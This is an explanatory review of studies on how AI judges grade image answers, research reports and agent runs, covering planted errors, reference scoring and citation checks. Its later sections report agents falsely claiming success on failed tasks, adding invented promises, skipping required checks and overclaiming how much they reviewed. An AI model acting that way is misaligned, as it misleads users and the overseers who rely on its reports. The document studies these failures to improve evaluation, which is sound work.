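The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct each answer against the image, then merge the corrected versions into one text and compare the original answers with it. This raised accuracy by about 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points across eight judges and two benchmarks, and roughly doubled the time per item in the only case timed. GPT-4o improved from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where detail was misleading, it improved from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

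A simpler version, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as a reference, reduced GPT-4o's bias but lowered its overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The judge began to reject true details because its own answer didn't mention them.

### Planted errors in answers about images

For *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer questions about images and then edit its answers to introduce a specific error, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador or changing a 15% rise to 12%. Human reviewers separated real errors from harmless changes and discarded errors that were too obvious to be useful. The full test has over 4,000 items, including generated images with planted faults.

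Four strong models acted as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. All could see the image. The table gives the range across the four for written answers. A good judge would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second.

| How the judge graded | Planted errors that did not affect the verdict | Harmless edits that did not affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
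| One answer, plain prompt | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| One answer, separate criteria | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Two answers, plain prompt | 13–23% | 13–18% |
| Two answers, separate criteria | 12–16% | 12–22% |

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two answers because judges miss the fewest errors that way. But the second column shows that judges usually treated the two answers differently even when both deserved the same grade, which makes the recommendation less convincing. If the judges mostly preferred the original in those cases too, some of their success with planted errors would come from a preference for unedited text rather than from checking the image.

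Scoring one answer at a time has the same problem. With the plain prompt, the judges changed their scores after 56% to 68% of the planted errors, but also after 50% to 57% of the harmless edits. For each judge, the two rates were only about 2 to 11 points apart. Some of the harmless edits may be debatable, because they were written as errors and reviewers then decided they didn't deserve a penalty. Even so, the results for planted errors alone make these judges look much better at telling errors from harmless edits than they are.

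Judges had more trouble with generated images. When they scored one image at a time, they missed up to 56% of the planted faults, and violations of physics, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, were the hardest to catch. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it generally made pairwise comparisons worse. The judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, but counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

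Gemini 3.1 Pro generally missed the fewest errors in the pairwise tests. It had also written the original answers, so familiarity with its own wording may have helped.

### Better at ranking than at scoring

The difference between comparing answers and scoring them also appears when the answers are not edited. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared three vision judges' scores with human marks from 1 to 5 on 5,717 answers. They used each judge's probabilities for the five marks to calculate an interval that should contain the human mark 90% of the time. A narrow interval means the judge's score predicts the human mark closely, while the widest possible interval, 4 points, covers the whole scale.

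Among 14 types of task, the judge LLaVA-Critic correlated most strongly with human scores on questions about charts, at 0.507. But its average interval there was 3.08 points wide, which covers most of the scale. On questions about image aesthetics, the correlation was lower, at 0.402, and the average interval was narrower, at 2.08 points. A judge can therefore rank answers roughly correctly even when its individual scores are imprecise, though the ranking here was only moderately good.

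The judges also scored answers that people marked 1 higher than people did, by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average, and scored answers that people marked 5 lower, by 0.7 to 1.0. A safety test that accepts every answer scored above 3 could therefore pass many bad ones.

Some of this comes from the human marks. Only one person marked each answer, and an answer that gets the lowest mark from one person will often deserve a slightly higher one. On a separate set of image captions with several raters each, the same judge's correlation rose to 0.906 and its interval shrank to 0.68 points. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues attribute the improvement to both cleaner labels and a better-defined task, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

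### Planted errors and ordinary errors

Editing answers is a good way to find errors that a judge misses. Suppose the evidence supports only "some", and someone changes "some" to "all" in an answer. If the judge gives both versions the same score, it has missed the error. Ordinary answers rarely allow such a clean comparison because they differ in many ways at once.

These experiments are much less useful for estimating how many errors a judge will miss in practice, because the experimenter chooses the mix of errors. The judges in Chen and colleagues' study would look worse on a test with more deleted hedges and better on one with more exaggerated quantifiers. Khan and colleagues removed the obvious errors, though ordinary answers contain them too.

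Planted errors can also be harder or easier to detect than ordinary ones. A model that can't answer a question correctly may write vaguely or make several related mistakes, which are warning signs a judge can detect. A single wrong word planted in an otherwise excellent answer comes without those signs. But an edit may also contradict something elsewhere in the answer, and then a judge can catch it without seeing the evidence.

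The way researchers select edits can exclude the errors they want to study. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as making the claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 such edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, its output described the change but labeled it unimportant. The test would have kept only errors that a model could already detect, so the researchers had people decide instead.

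Changing "dalmatian" to "labrador" changes the text, so a blind judge's score may move even though the judge cannot see which dog is in the photograph. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions of stability and response, that movement would count as a success whether the score rises or falls. Checking that the score falls for the wrong breed is better, but a judge that rates dalmatians as more likely would still pass. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the sentence and swap the photograph.

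## Scoring answers against a reference

A judge that can't see a photograph can still compare an answer with a reference written by someone who looked at it. The photograph then affects the score only through that one reference, and the score measures how well the answer agrees with it, under the judge's idea of agreement. Suppose the reference is "a dalmatian beside a red car". The judge can reject "a labrador beside a red car" without seeing the photograph. But if an answer adds that the dog wears a blue collar, the judge has to ignore that detail, reward it or mark it down, with nothing in the reference to show which is right. If an answer says only "a spotted dog near a car", the judge has to decide whether that is close enough to the reference.

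### LLaVA's text-only judge

An early example is *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers used a text-only version of GPT-4 to grade LLaVA, so they gave GPT-4 written descriptions instead of the images.

1. LLaVA looked at an image and answered a question about it.
2. GPT-4 answered the same question from a description of the image. This became the reference.
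3. GPT-4 then read the question, the description and both answers, and gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.
4. LLaVA's result was its mark as a percentage of the reference's mark.

This score is relative because it depends on the reference answer's mark as well as the system's own. LLaVA scored 85.1% on 90 questions about 30 everyday photographs, and 67.3% on 60 harder questions about 24 images that included memes, paintings and sketches. Two older models scored 38.1% and 19.1% on the harder set, so the method could at least separate systems that were far apart. It was also stable, as the average varied by only about 0.3 points when GPT-4 graded the same LLaVA answers three times.

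The description gave the judge some information about the image, but descriptions leave things out. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, and Liu and colleagues count this as a mistake because the fridge held strawberries and yogurt but no strawberry yogurt. However, the description lists one small cup whose flavour is "unknown", so a judge that relied on it could not be sure that LLaVA was wrong.

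Liu and colleagues called the reference an "approximate theoretical upper bound", which is reasonable if the description contains everything relevant. But if it omits the label on a cup, for example, a model that can read the label has information the reference's author lacked, and the judge cannot confirm what the model read.

The highest figure, 96.5% on questions that called for reasoning about a scene, may partly reflect how well LLaVA had learned to answer like GPT-4. Liu and colleagues had trained LLaVA on 158,000 examples that text-only GPT models wrote from image descriptions, and they used the same procedure to write the questions in that test. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and did the scoring. The figure for reasoning was 81.7% on the harder images, but both the images and the descriptions were different, so the drop doesn't show how large this effect was.

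### Ratios and shares

Later benchmarks kept the relative score but changed the formula. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 research tasks for systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In early trials, a judge that marked reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. They therefore had the judge read each report beside a reference report and mark both on a list of criteria that a model had drawn up for the task. The criteria cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Weighted averages of the marks give one total for each report, and the score is

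score = target total / (target total + reference total)

A report that gets the same marks as the reference scores 0.5, shown as 50 in published tables, because the score is the report's share of their combined marks. LLaVA's formula would give the same report 100%, because it divides the report's marks by the reference's. Either score can be calculated from the other, since the ratio equals the share divided by one minus the share.

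| System's mark | Reference's mark | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 75% | 0.429 |
| 7 | 9 | 77.8% | 0.438 |
| 7 | 8 | 87.5% | 0.467 |
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 9 | 8 | 112.5% | 0.529 |
| 10 | 9 | 111.1% | 0.526 |
| 10 | 8 | 125% | 0.556 |

The first two rows show what happens when the judge gives both answers a point that neither has earned, perhaps for a confident figure that it can't check. The error doesn't cancel, even though it affects both answers equally. The weaker system's score rises from 75% to 77.8%, or from 0.429 to 0.438. The score of a system that is already ahead of the reference falls from 112.5% to 111.1%, or from 0.529 to 0.526. The extra point therefore moves every system's score closer to parity with the reference. Only a proportional error cancels, such as when a judge inflates every mark by a tenth. Subtracting one mark from the other would have removed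 the extra point.

If only the system gets the unearned point, the error is larger. A score of 6 against 8 becomes 7 against 8, which raises the ratio by 12.5 percentage points. This is more likely when the system has learned to include impressive figures and the reference's author was more careful.

The share also compresses the differences between systems. Near 50, one point on the share corresponds to about four points on the ratio. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences between scores rather than absolute values, and they liken scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100. The advice about rankings is sound, but proportional differences between shares understate the differences between the marks. On a single task, a share of 45 means that the report earned 82% of the reference's mark, not 90%.

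### Systems that pass the reference

DeepResearch Bench took its reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research. In the first published results, Gemini Deep Research scored highest, with 48.88, close to the 50 that a system should average against its own reports. The judge was also a Gemini model. OpenAI's system scored 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and xAI's Grok 40.24.

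The benchmark is still in use with the same references. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives results from September 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. All four systems now score above 50. The third column converts each average score to a ratio, which is approximate because the benchmark averages the shares of separate tasks. The last column gives the same systems' results on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark that uses expert-written criteria and no reference report.

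| System | DeepResearch Bench | Approximate percentage of the reference's mark | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 123% | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 122% | 74.21 |
| Claude | 53.43 | 115% | 72.91 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 101% | 64.92 |

The two benchmarks rank the systems in the same order, which gives some support to Du and colleagues' advice. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 0.30 on one and 5.62 on the other, but the scales differ, so we can't tell from either gap how much better LongCat's reports are.

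A reference report is a poor substitute for evidence once a system writes better reports than the reference. When a report is worse than the reference, the judge can often find what it lacks by comparing the two. A better report contains material that the reference does not, and the judge has to decide from the report alone whether that material is true. The problem is worse when the reference is old. A report from September 2026 may rightly give a newer figure than a reference from April 2025, and a judge that treats the reference as correct could mark the newer figure down.

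The scale may also leave little room to score above the reference. If the judge gives the reference 8 out of 10, even a perfect report can't score above 0.556. In practice the judge marks the reference again each time it grades a new report, and it can raise this limit by giving the reference a lower mark beside a strong competitor. A report marked 9 beside a reference marked 6 scores 0.6. But the denominator then changes from one system to the next, so the reference is no longer a fixed standard.

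*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the share detects a real change in quality, using 40 research reports. A coding model revised each report three times, making one version better, one worse and one of equal quality, and people confirmed the direction of each change. The test was whether each revision's score moved the right way from the original's.

The DeepResearch Bench method recognised 12 of 40 improvements, 20 of 40 degradations and 17 of 39 equivalents, or 41% overall. Always giving the same answer would get 34%. Wu and colleagues also chose the cut-off for "no change" on these same revisions, which inflates the result. Their own method got 65%, though it used a different judge model and compared the revisions directly with the originals. The DeepResearch Bench method compares each version only with the Gemini report, so noise in the two separate comparisons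 can hide a small change between versions. The test is weaker evidence about whole systems, whose averages over 100 tasks are much less noisy. Du and colleagues found a strong linear correlation between those averages and experts' marks, but from only four systems.

### The citation check beside the score

None of the marks described so far depend on opening the pages that a report cites. DeepResearch Bench removes the citation formatting before the judge reads a report, because long citations can disturb the scoring. Du and colleagues check the citations separately. A model extracts each statement along with the URL it cites, a program fetches the page, and a second call to the model decides whether the page supports the statement.

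This check is necessary because the two results can be very far apart. Three systems in the original results had almost the same report score:

| System | Report score | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 93.7% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 83.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.22 | 39.4% |

These systems have similar report scores, but in one of them, most of the citations didn't support the statements attached to them. Du and colleagues didn't intend the report score to measure citation support, and they publish the results of a citation check alongside it. The report score can mislead when people quote it alone. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* includes no results from the citation check, and it rightly adds that even a page that supports a statement may be an unreliable source.

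### When a reference helps

DeepResearch Bench can't show whether a reference is as good as the evidence, because nobody has marked which statements in its reports are true. Kumar and colleagues, whose experiments gave the same judge different views, tested this on two kinds of material with known errors. For news summaries, the reference was a correct summary of the same article that a person had written. For factual questions, it was the one correct answer. These are the judge's balanced accuracies:

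| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the news summaries, giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing. Adding the reference to the article made the judge's verdicts worse. It caught more of the faulty sentences (93% rather than 84%), but the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The result held in two further runs with fresh verdicts, which gave 0.619 and 0.627 for the article with the reference, and 0.555 and 0.551 for the reference alone.

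Kumar and colleagues explain this by pointing out that one article can have many good summaries. Two people who summarise the same article will choose different facts. If a sentence is true to the article but covers something the reference left out, a judge that relies on the reference will flag it as unsupported.

That explains why the reference fails on its own. It is less clear why the judge still makes mistakes when it also has the article, which contains the support. Kumar and colleagues offer the interpretation that the judge compares the two short summaries because this is easier than searching a long article for the relevant passage. They found that the false-positive rate of the judge with both texts was much closer to the rate with only the reference (15 points apart) than to the rate with only the article (39 points apart).

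On the questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, because a correct answer to such a question mostly repeats the reference. With the reference, the judge flagged only 4.4% of the correct answers, against about 15% when it had the supporting facts. The share of wrong answers it caught is a fairer comparison, and that was only slightly higher with the reference, at 88% against 85%. About three quarters of the gain in balanced accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms. Raising fewer false alarms still makes a judge better, and two repeat runs gave balanced accuracies of 0.922 and 0.920.

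So a reference seems to help when it gives the only acceptable answer, and to hurt when it is one of many. This rests on one judge and one dataset of each kind, and the test on questions by Kumar and colleagues was only an exploratory follow-up. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the reference reports in DeepResearch Bench need careful handling, since a research task allows at least as many good answers as a news article allows good summaries. The DeepResearch Bench judge doesn't treat the reference as a list of permitted facts, which should reduce the problem, though nobody has measured by how much.

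### Leaving the image out on purpose

Some researchers have the evidence but choose not to show it to the judge. Guo and colleagues withhold it in their visual benchmark so that the judge doesn't decide for itself what the evidence shows. They instruct the judge to treat the reference answer as correct wherever the candidate's answer disagrees with it, and to ignore any extra correct detail.

Their argument is a good one for questions such as the benchmark's task of judging whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars. Models are bad at this. When Guo and colleagues classified the failures on questions of fit and feasibility, 62% came from misjudging size, and across the whole benchmark 53% of failures were errors of perception. A judge that looked at the picture would tend to agree with systems that misread it in the same way, even when a correct reference contradicted them.

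Most tasks are also narrow enough that a reference ought to work. About 72% have a single criterion, and the admission rules exclude questions on which reviewers' interpretations differed. The high human score suggests that the references are mostly what a careful viewer would say. The human score was a little lower, at 89.1%, on questions about social situations, such as why somebody stops running after a bus. Guo and colleagues say that results on questions about people's thoughts and motives should be read as agreement with annotators, not as facts about the people in the pictures.

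Judges from three companies also graded the same answers from five models. They agreed on over 95% of the verdicts, and Claude Opus 5 didn't favour its own answers. This suggests that the judges match answers to references reliably. Their agreement can't reveal a wrong reference, because all three received the same references, which they were instructed to treat as correct.

Researchers can also hide information other than evidence from a judge. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether a misleading sentence can override what a model sees. In one item, the image shows salt going into coffee, while the accompanying text describes sugar. The judge, GPT-4o mini, never saw the images. It received the question, the model's answer, a reference answer, the accompanying text and a label marking that text as true, false or irrelevant. When the text was labeled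 false, the label could have biased the judge toward finding that the model had been misled.

Lai and Huang therefore had 1,799 answers graded again without the text or the label. The average score fell by only 0.8 points, so knowing the condition hadn't inflated the results much. Individual verdicts changed more than the average. The two gradings agreed on 90.2% of answers overall and on 85.7% of those where the text was false, the most important condition in the study.

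One author checked 719 of the original verdicts with the image in view and accepted 718. If that sample is typical, most of the disagreements between the two gradings were mistakes by the judge that had less information, and hiding the condition made grading somewhat less accurate. But the author could see each verdict before deciding whether to accept it, which makes agreement easier.

The judge lacked the image in both gradings, so the 0.8-point gap is not evidence that a judge can do without it. Both times, the judge relied on reference answers that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written from the pictures. In the audit, the author checked only whether each verdict matched the reference. Lai and Huang acknowledge that no person has independently checked the references, so an error in one would have gone undetected in both gradings and the audit.

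### Adding checks of outside sources

A judge of research reports can look things up instead of relying on a reference. Wu and colleagues built CompareDR partly for this purpose. It contains 40 tasks, 360 reports from nine systems, and 1,099 criteria that people reviewed before grading began. Some criteria apply to a single report and others to a pair.

Checking every claim in a long report would be expensive, so the judge asks for checks selectively:

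1. While it scores a criterion or compares two reports, the judge may pick out a claim whose truth could change its verdict. It quotes the exact passage and explains what depends on it.
2. A second model reads the pages cited in that passage and, if they don't settle the question, runs a limited search.
3. The findings go back to the judge, which keeps or changes its verdict on that one point. Its instructions say that a page it couldn't open doesn't count as evidence that the claim is false.

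One report on removing alcohol from wine gave temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study it cited described a different technology. After the check, the judge lowered the report's mark for evidence from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report relied on a study listed simply as "2024". The check showed that the study came out that September, and the judge again lowered the mark from 4 to 3. After a third check, the judge raised a mark from 4 to 5 because official documentation confirmed a technical claim about computer memory. The judge could not have settled any of these points by reading the reports more carefully.

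Yet the checks made no difference to the headline result. Wu and colleagues compared the judge's overall preferences with a person's on 80 pairs of reports:

| Version of the judge | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.25% |
| Without the findings of the checks | 86.25% |
| Criteria for pairs only | 82.5% |
| Criteria for single reports only | 77.5% |
| Plain comparison of the two full reports | 83.75% |

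The full method matched 69 of the 80 preferences both with and without the findings. The plain comparison matched 67, a difference well within the margin of error. Using both kinds of criteria seems to help more than checking sources does, though that is also uncertain with only 80 pairs.

This test could hardly have detected a benefit from checking sources, so its result doesn't show that checking is useless. As with the psychiatrists' ratings, the standard was missing the same information as the measure. The person who stated the preferences received the task, definitions of the dimensions and two anonymous reports, but not the findings of any check. A plausible false claim would have fooled both that person and the unaided judge, and a judge that correctly caught it might have agreed with the person less often as a result.

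The checks also have little effect on the total score. On a typical task, moving one evidence criterion by one step changes a report's total by one or two points out of 100, while the nine systems' average totals range from 38 to 83. A few corrections will therefore rarely reverse a preference between reports whose totals are far apart. The judge and the person agreed least on the evidence dimension, at 58.75%, which is where we would expect them to disagree if either had better information.

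The checks also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues found cases with the wrong publication year, and others in which the judge went against its instructions and lowered a mark because a source was inaccessible. The finding about the wine study left out part of what the study said about recovering aromas.

Measuring how much the checks help would require planting false claims in reports and counting how many the judge catches with and without the checks. The experiment with revised reports doesn't do this, because its editing plans changed the analysis and presentation but kept the factual material the same.

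## Judging agents by their final reports

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually sends a reply describing what it did. The record of every tool call and its result is also evidence of how the run went, as is the state of the environment afterwards, such as the entries in a payments database. The builders of an automated judge choose which of these to give it, and auditors checking for misaligned conduct face the same choice.

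The agent's reply, the record of its actions, and the database can disagree. Suppose an agent refunds a customer without checking eligibility, and the customer happens to be eligible. The reply is true and the database is right, but the record shows that the agent skipped a required check. If the agent announces a refund that it never issued, the reply may look just as good, but both the record and the database show the problem. If it issues the right refund and then promises a voucher that doesn't exist, a judge that checks only the payment will find nothing wrong. To catch the false promise, the judge must compare the reply with the record.

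### Six planted faults

Mohammadi's simulated support desk has seven tools for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A fixed script produces a correct run for each of six situations, from a full-price refund to an order that belongs to someone else. A program then changes one step of a correct run and replays the result, so every fault has an exact label without human annotation. The desk will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, because a real payment system would do the same. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs for each of six faults.

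A model with 14 billion parameters judged all 400 runs twice. The first time, it read only the request and the final reply. The second time, it read all the steps and had instructions to check them one by one.

| Planted fault | Final outcome | Reply changed? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Paired discrimination, reply only | Paired discrimination, checking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | Correct | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
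| Asks for the policy on an invented item | Correct | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | Correct in half the runs | No | 74% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Wrong | No | 76% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Wrong | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Going by recall, the reply-only judge catches between 34% and 76% of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Paired discrimination, which subtracts the judge's flag rate on the correct originals, tells a different story. The judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with a needless order look-up, and it also flagged 17 of the 50 correct originals:

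paired discrimination = 17/50 − 17/50 = 0

This result was almost inevitable, because the judge received identical text for both runs in each pair. For the invented promises, the judge flagged 25 of the faulty runs and 17 of the originals, a difference of 8 in 50, or 0.16.

Recall varied between the four faults because Mohammadi's program could plant some of them only in certain runs. An agent can skip the eligibility check or pay the wrong amount only where a refund is due, so the program planted those two faults in refund runs, whose replies the judge tended to flag even without a fault. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that passed the case to a person.

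Reporting recall alongside the judge's overall false-positive rate wouldn't have fixed this. The judge flagged 76% of the wrong refunds and 33% of all correct runs, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.72 on a fault it couldn't see. But two thirds of those correct runs involve no refund. Pairing removes the problem because it compares each faulty run only with its own original.

Sorting the faults by outcome doesn't fix the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that didn't, which makes it look able to detect bad outcomes. After pairing, the figures are 0.39 and 0.05, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

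Mohammadi later reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, a drop of up to 54 points, even though the judge was shown the same information. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

### Access or instructions?

The step-checking judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged but missed most of the invented promises. It flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Whether it caught a promise depended on the wording. Of the four promises the program could add, the judge flagged the one about an apology voucher all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without helping, because none of the three samples flagged most of the missed promises.

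The two judges differed in both their instructions and the material they were given, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations. These runs included every missing original, so each fault could be paired with its original.

| What the judge read | What it was told to do | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
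| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

(The −0.01 is one pair out of 200, and reflects slight randomness in the serving software.)

The judge needed to see the agent's steps to catch faults that left the reply unchanged, and telling it to check those steps raised its result from 0.69 to 1.00. When its instructions covered only the reply, the judge with the steps still flagged all 100 refunds that lacked a check or had the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 needless look-ups.

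These rates come from scripted runs at one simulated desk and from two small models that Mohammadi ran locally, so they may not hold elsewhere. The reply-only judge's zero is an exception because it follows from the identical views. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but with so few runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

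### When the agent claims success

Scripted runs can't show how often agents misreport their own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 recorded runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test that compares the final state with the correct one. The final state was wrong in 1,730 of them. Advani calls a failed run a "false success" if the agent's last message claims the job is done, for example that a refund has gone through. Text patterns identified 616 false successes, 36% of the failures. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

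False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but telecom is the only such domain and differs in other ways too. The share also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Five models then judged about 300 of the runs. Each gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to have failed. Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Unlike recall, AUROC doesn't depend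 on the cut-off for flagging a run.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, with the agent's last message removed, and scored 0.58 with the whole conversation. These judges could see far more evidence than Mohammadi's reply-only judge, because they could read the tool calls and their results. Three of them were also tested with the task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best of those scored 0.63. The judges had much of the relevant evidence but used it poorly. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might do better.

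Advani attributes the judges' errors to trust in confident language. Three judges' failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended in a claim of success than for runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. This trust probably explains some of the errors. But removing the last message improved four of the five judges by less than 0.08 and made the fifth slightly worse, so the errors must have another cause as well.

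Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. All 200 runs in that test had failed, but the agent had reported success in half of them and failure in the other half. A judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would therefore score 0.5. The judges saw only a list of calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, without the results. The 0.54 shows that they couldn't tell from the calls which agents had misreported a failure. The tau2-bench test, not this one, measured whether judges mistook failures for successes.

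AppWorld is more informative about the agents. Each agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with such a report, the agent reported success. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two agent designs that never reported failure.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better than the judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best judge. The classifier has learned which wording tends to go with failure in this benchmark and, like the judges, doesn't check the database. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The labels also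 raised its score somewhat, because they used text patterns to define a false success.

An agent can have the evidence of its own failure and still claim success. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge, shown only the final images the agents had already received, recognised about 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with a clean context. These are recall figures, so their value depends on how many true claims the same judge would reject.

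### Satisfied, although the task had failed

Companies often use customer satisfaction as a stand-in for success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 tau2-bench conversations between agents and simulated customers. The raters were not told which tasks had succeeded. They were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, meaning a score of at least 5 out of 7, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%).

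Tasks with high satisfaction ratings failed about as often as tasks in the whole sample, where the failure rate was 57.3%. Satisfaction ratings were therefore essentially useless for judging whether a task had succeeded. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness were no better.

The raters read transcripts of simulated customers, so the result doesn't directly describe real customers, who may find out a week later that no refund has arrived. Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at human ratings of maths tutoring. The final answer was wrong in 12 of the 31 conversations (39%) that people rated 8 out of 10 or higher. They compare this with a ceiling of 20%, which they consider lenient, rather than with the failure rate across all the tutoring conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether satisfaction predicted a correct answer.

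Language models also rated the conversations from all 25 agent configurations in the study. One judge, which saw neither the tool calls nor the task, rated how the conversation would feel to a shopper, and its AUROC for success was 0.49. Another judge saw both and rated policy adherence and whether the task was resolved. Its AUROC was 0.73. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each judge saw. They may be right, but the judges also answered different questions, and separating the two causes would require a test like Mohammadi's four combinations.

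The judge with the evidence ranked the 25 configurations almost exactly as the benchmark's own checks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It was far less dependable for close decisions, which a company choosing between two good candidates usually faces. When the true success rates of two configurations were within 10 points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps.

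### Changes that don't appear on the screen

Judges of phone agents usually work from screenshots, which show only part of the phone's state. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs on Android phones for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* and had people label each one a success or a failure. They tried six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

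They then examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and the judges had marked 30 of them as failures when the agent had succeeded. Seven of those 30 involved a change that no screenshot showed. In one, the agent added a list of songs to the playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so the judges never saw the songs in it. Hidden state can also lead judges to pass a failed run. In another run, an agent typed a note with the right name and text but didn't save it, and the judges passed the run although the file didn't exist.

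Invisible changes were a minor cause overall. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, they explained only one of 78 hard cases. That model's mistakes were mostly failures it accepted, often because it overlooked a condition in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park. GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely on the last screenshot and miss that the agent had finished the job earlier. More screenshots help with this. In Wang and colleagues' simple method, using 48 screenshots spread over the run instead of only the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

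The human labels have some of the same weakness, because the annotators worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning. AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks in the collection, has programs that inspect the phone's state directly, and their results agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of its runs. Wang and colleagues count the disagreements as errors by the programs, but the annotators may have been wrong in some of them.

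The choice of judge also affected training. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of its reward. Its success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% when the reward came from a program that inspected the phone, and 39.9% to 45.4% when it came from a language model that judged the screenshots. The same program did the final scoring, which gives the agent trained with it an advantage.

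### Checking claims against a measured record

A judge doesn't need the whole record if someone has extracted the part that answers the question. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for a narrow question, whether agents report honestly how much they have read. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing 100 code files or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

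1. A program searched the results of the agent's tool calls for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough for that file to count as opened.
2. If the agent had opened every file, the run needed no judge.
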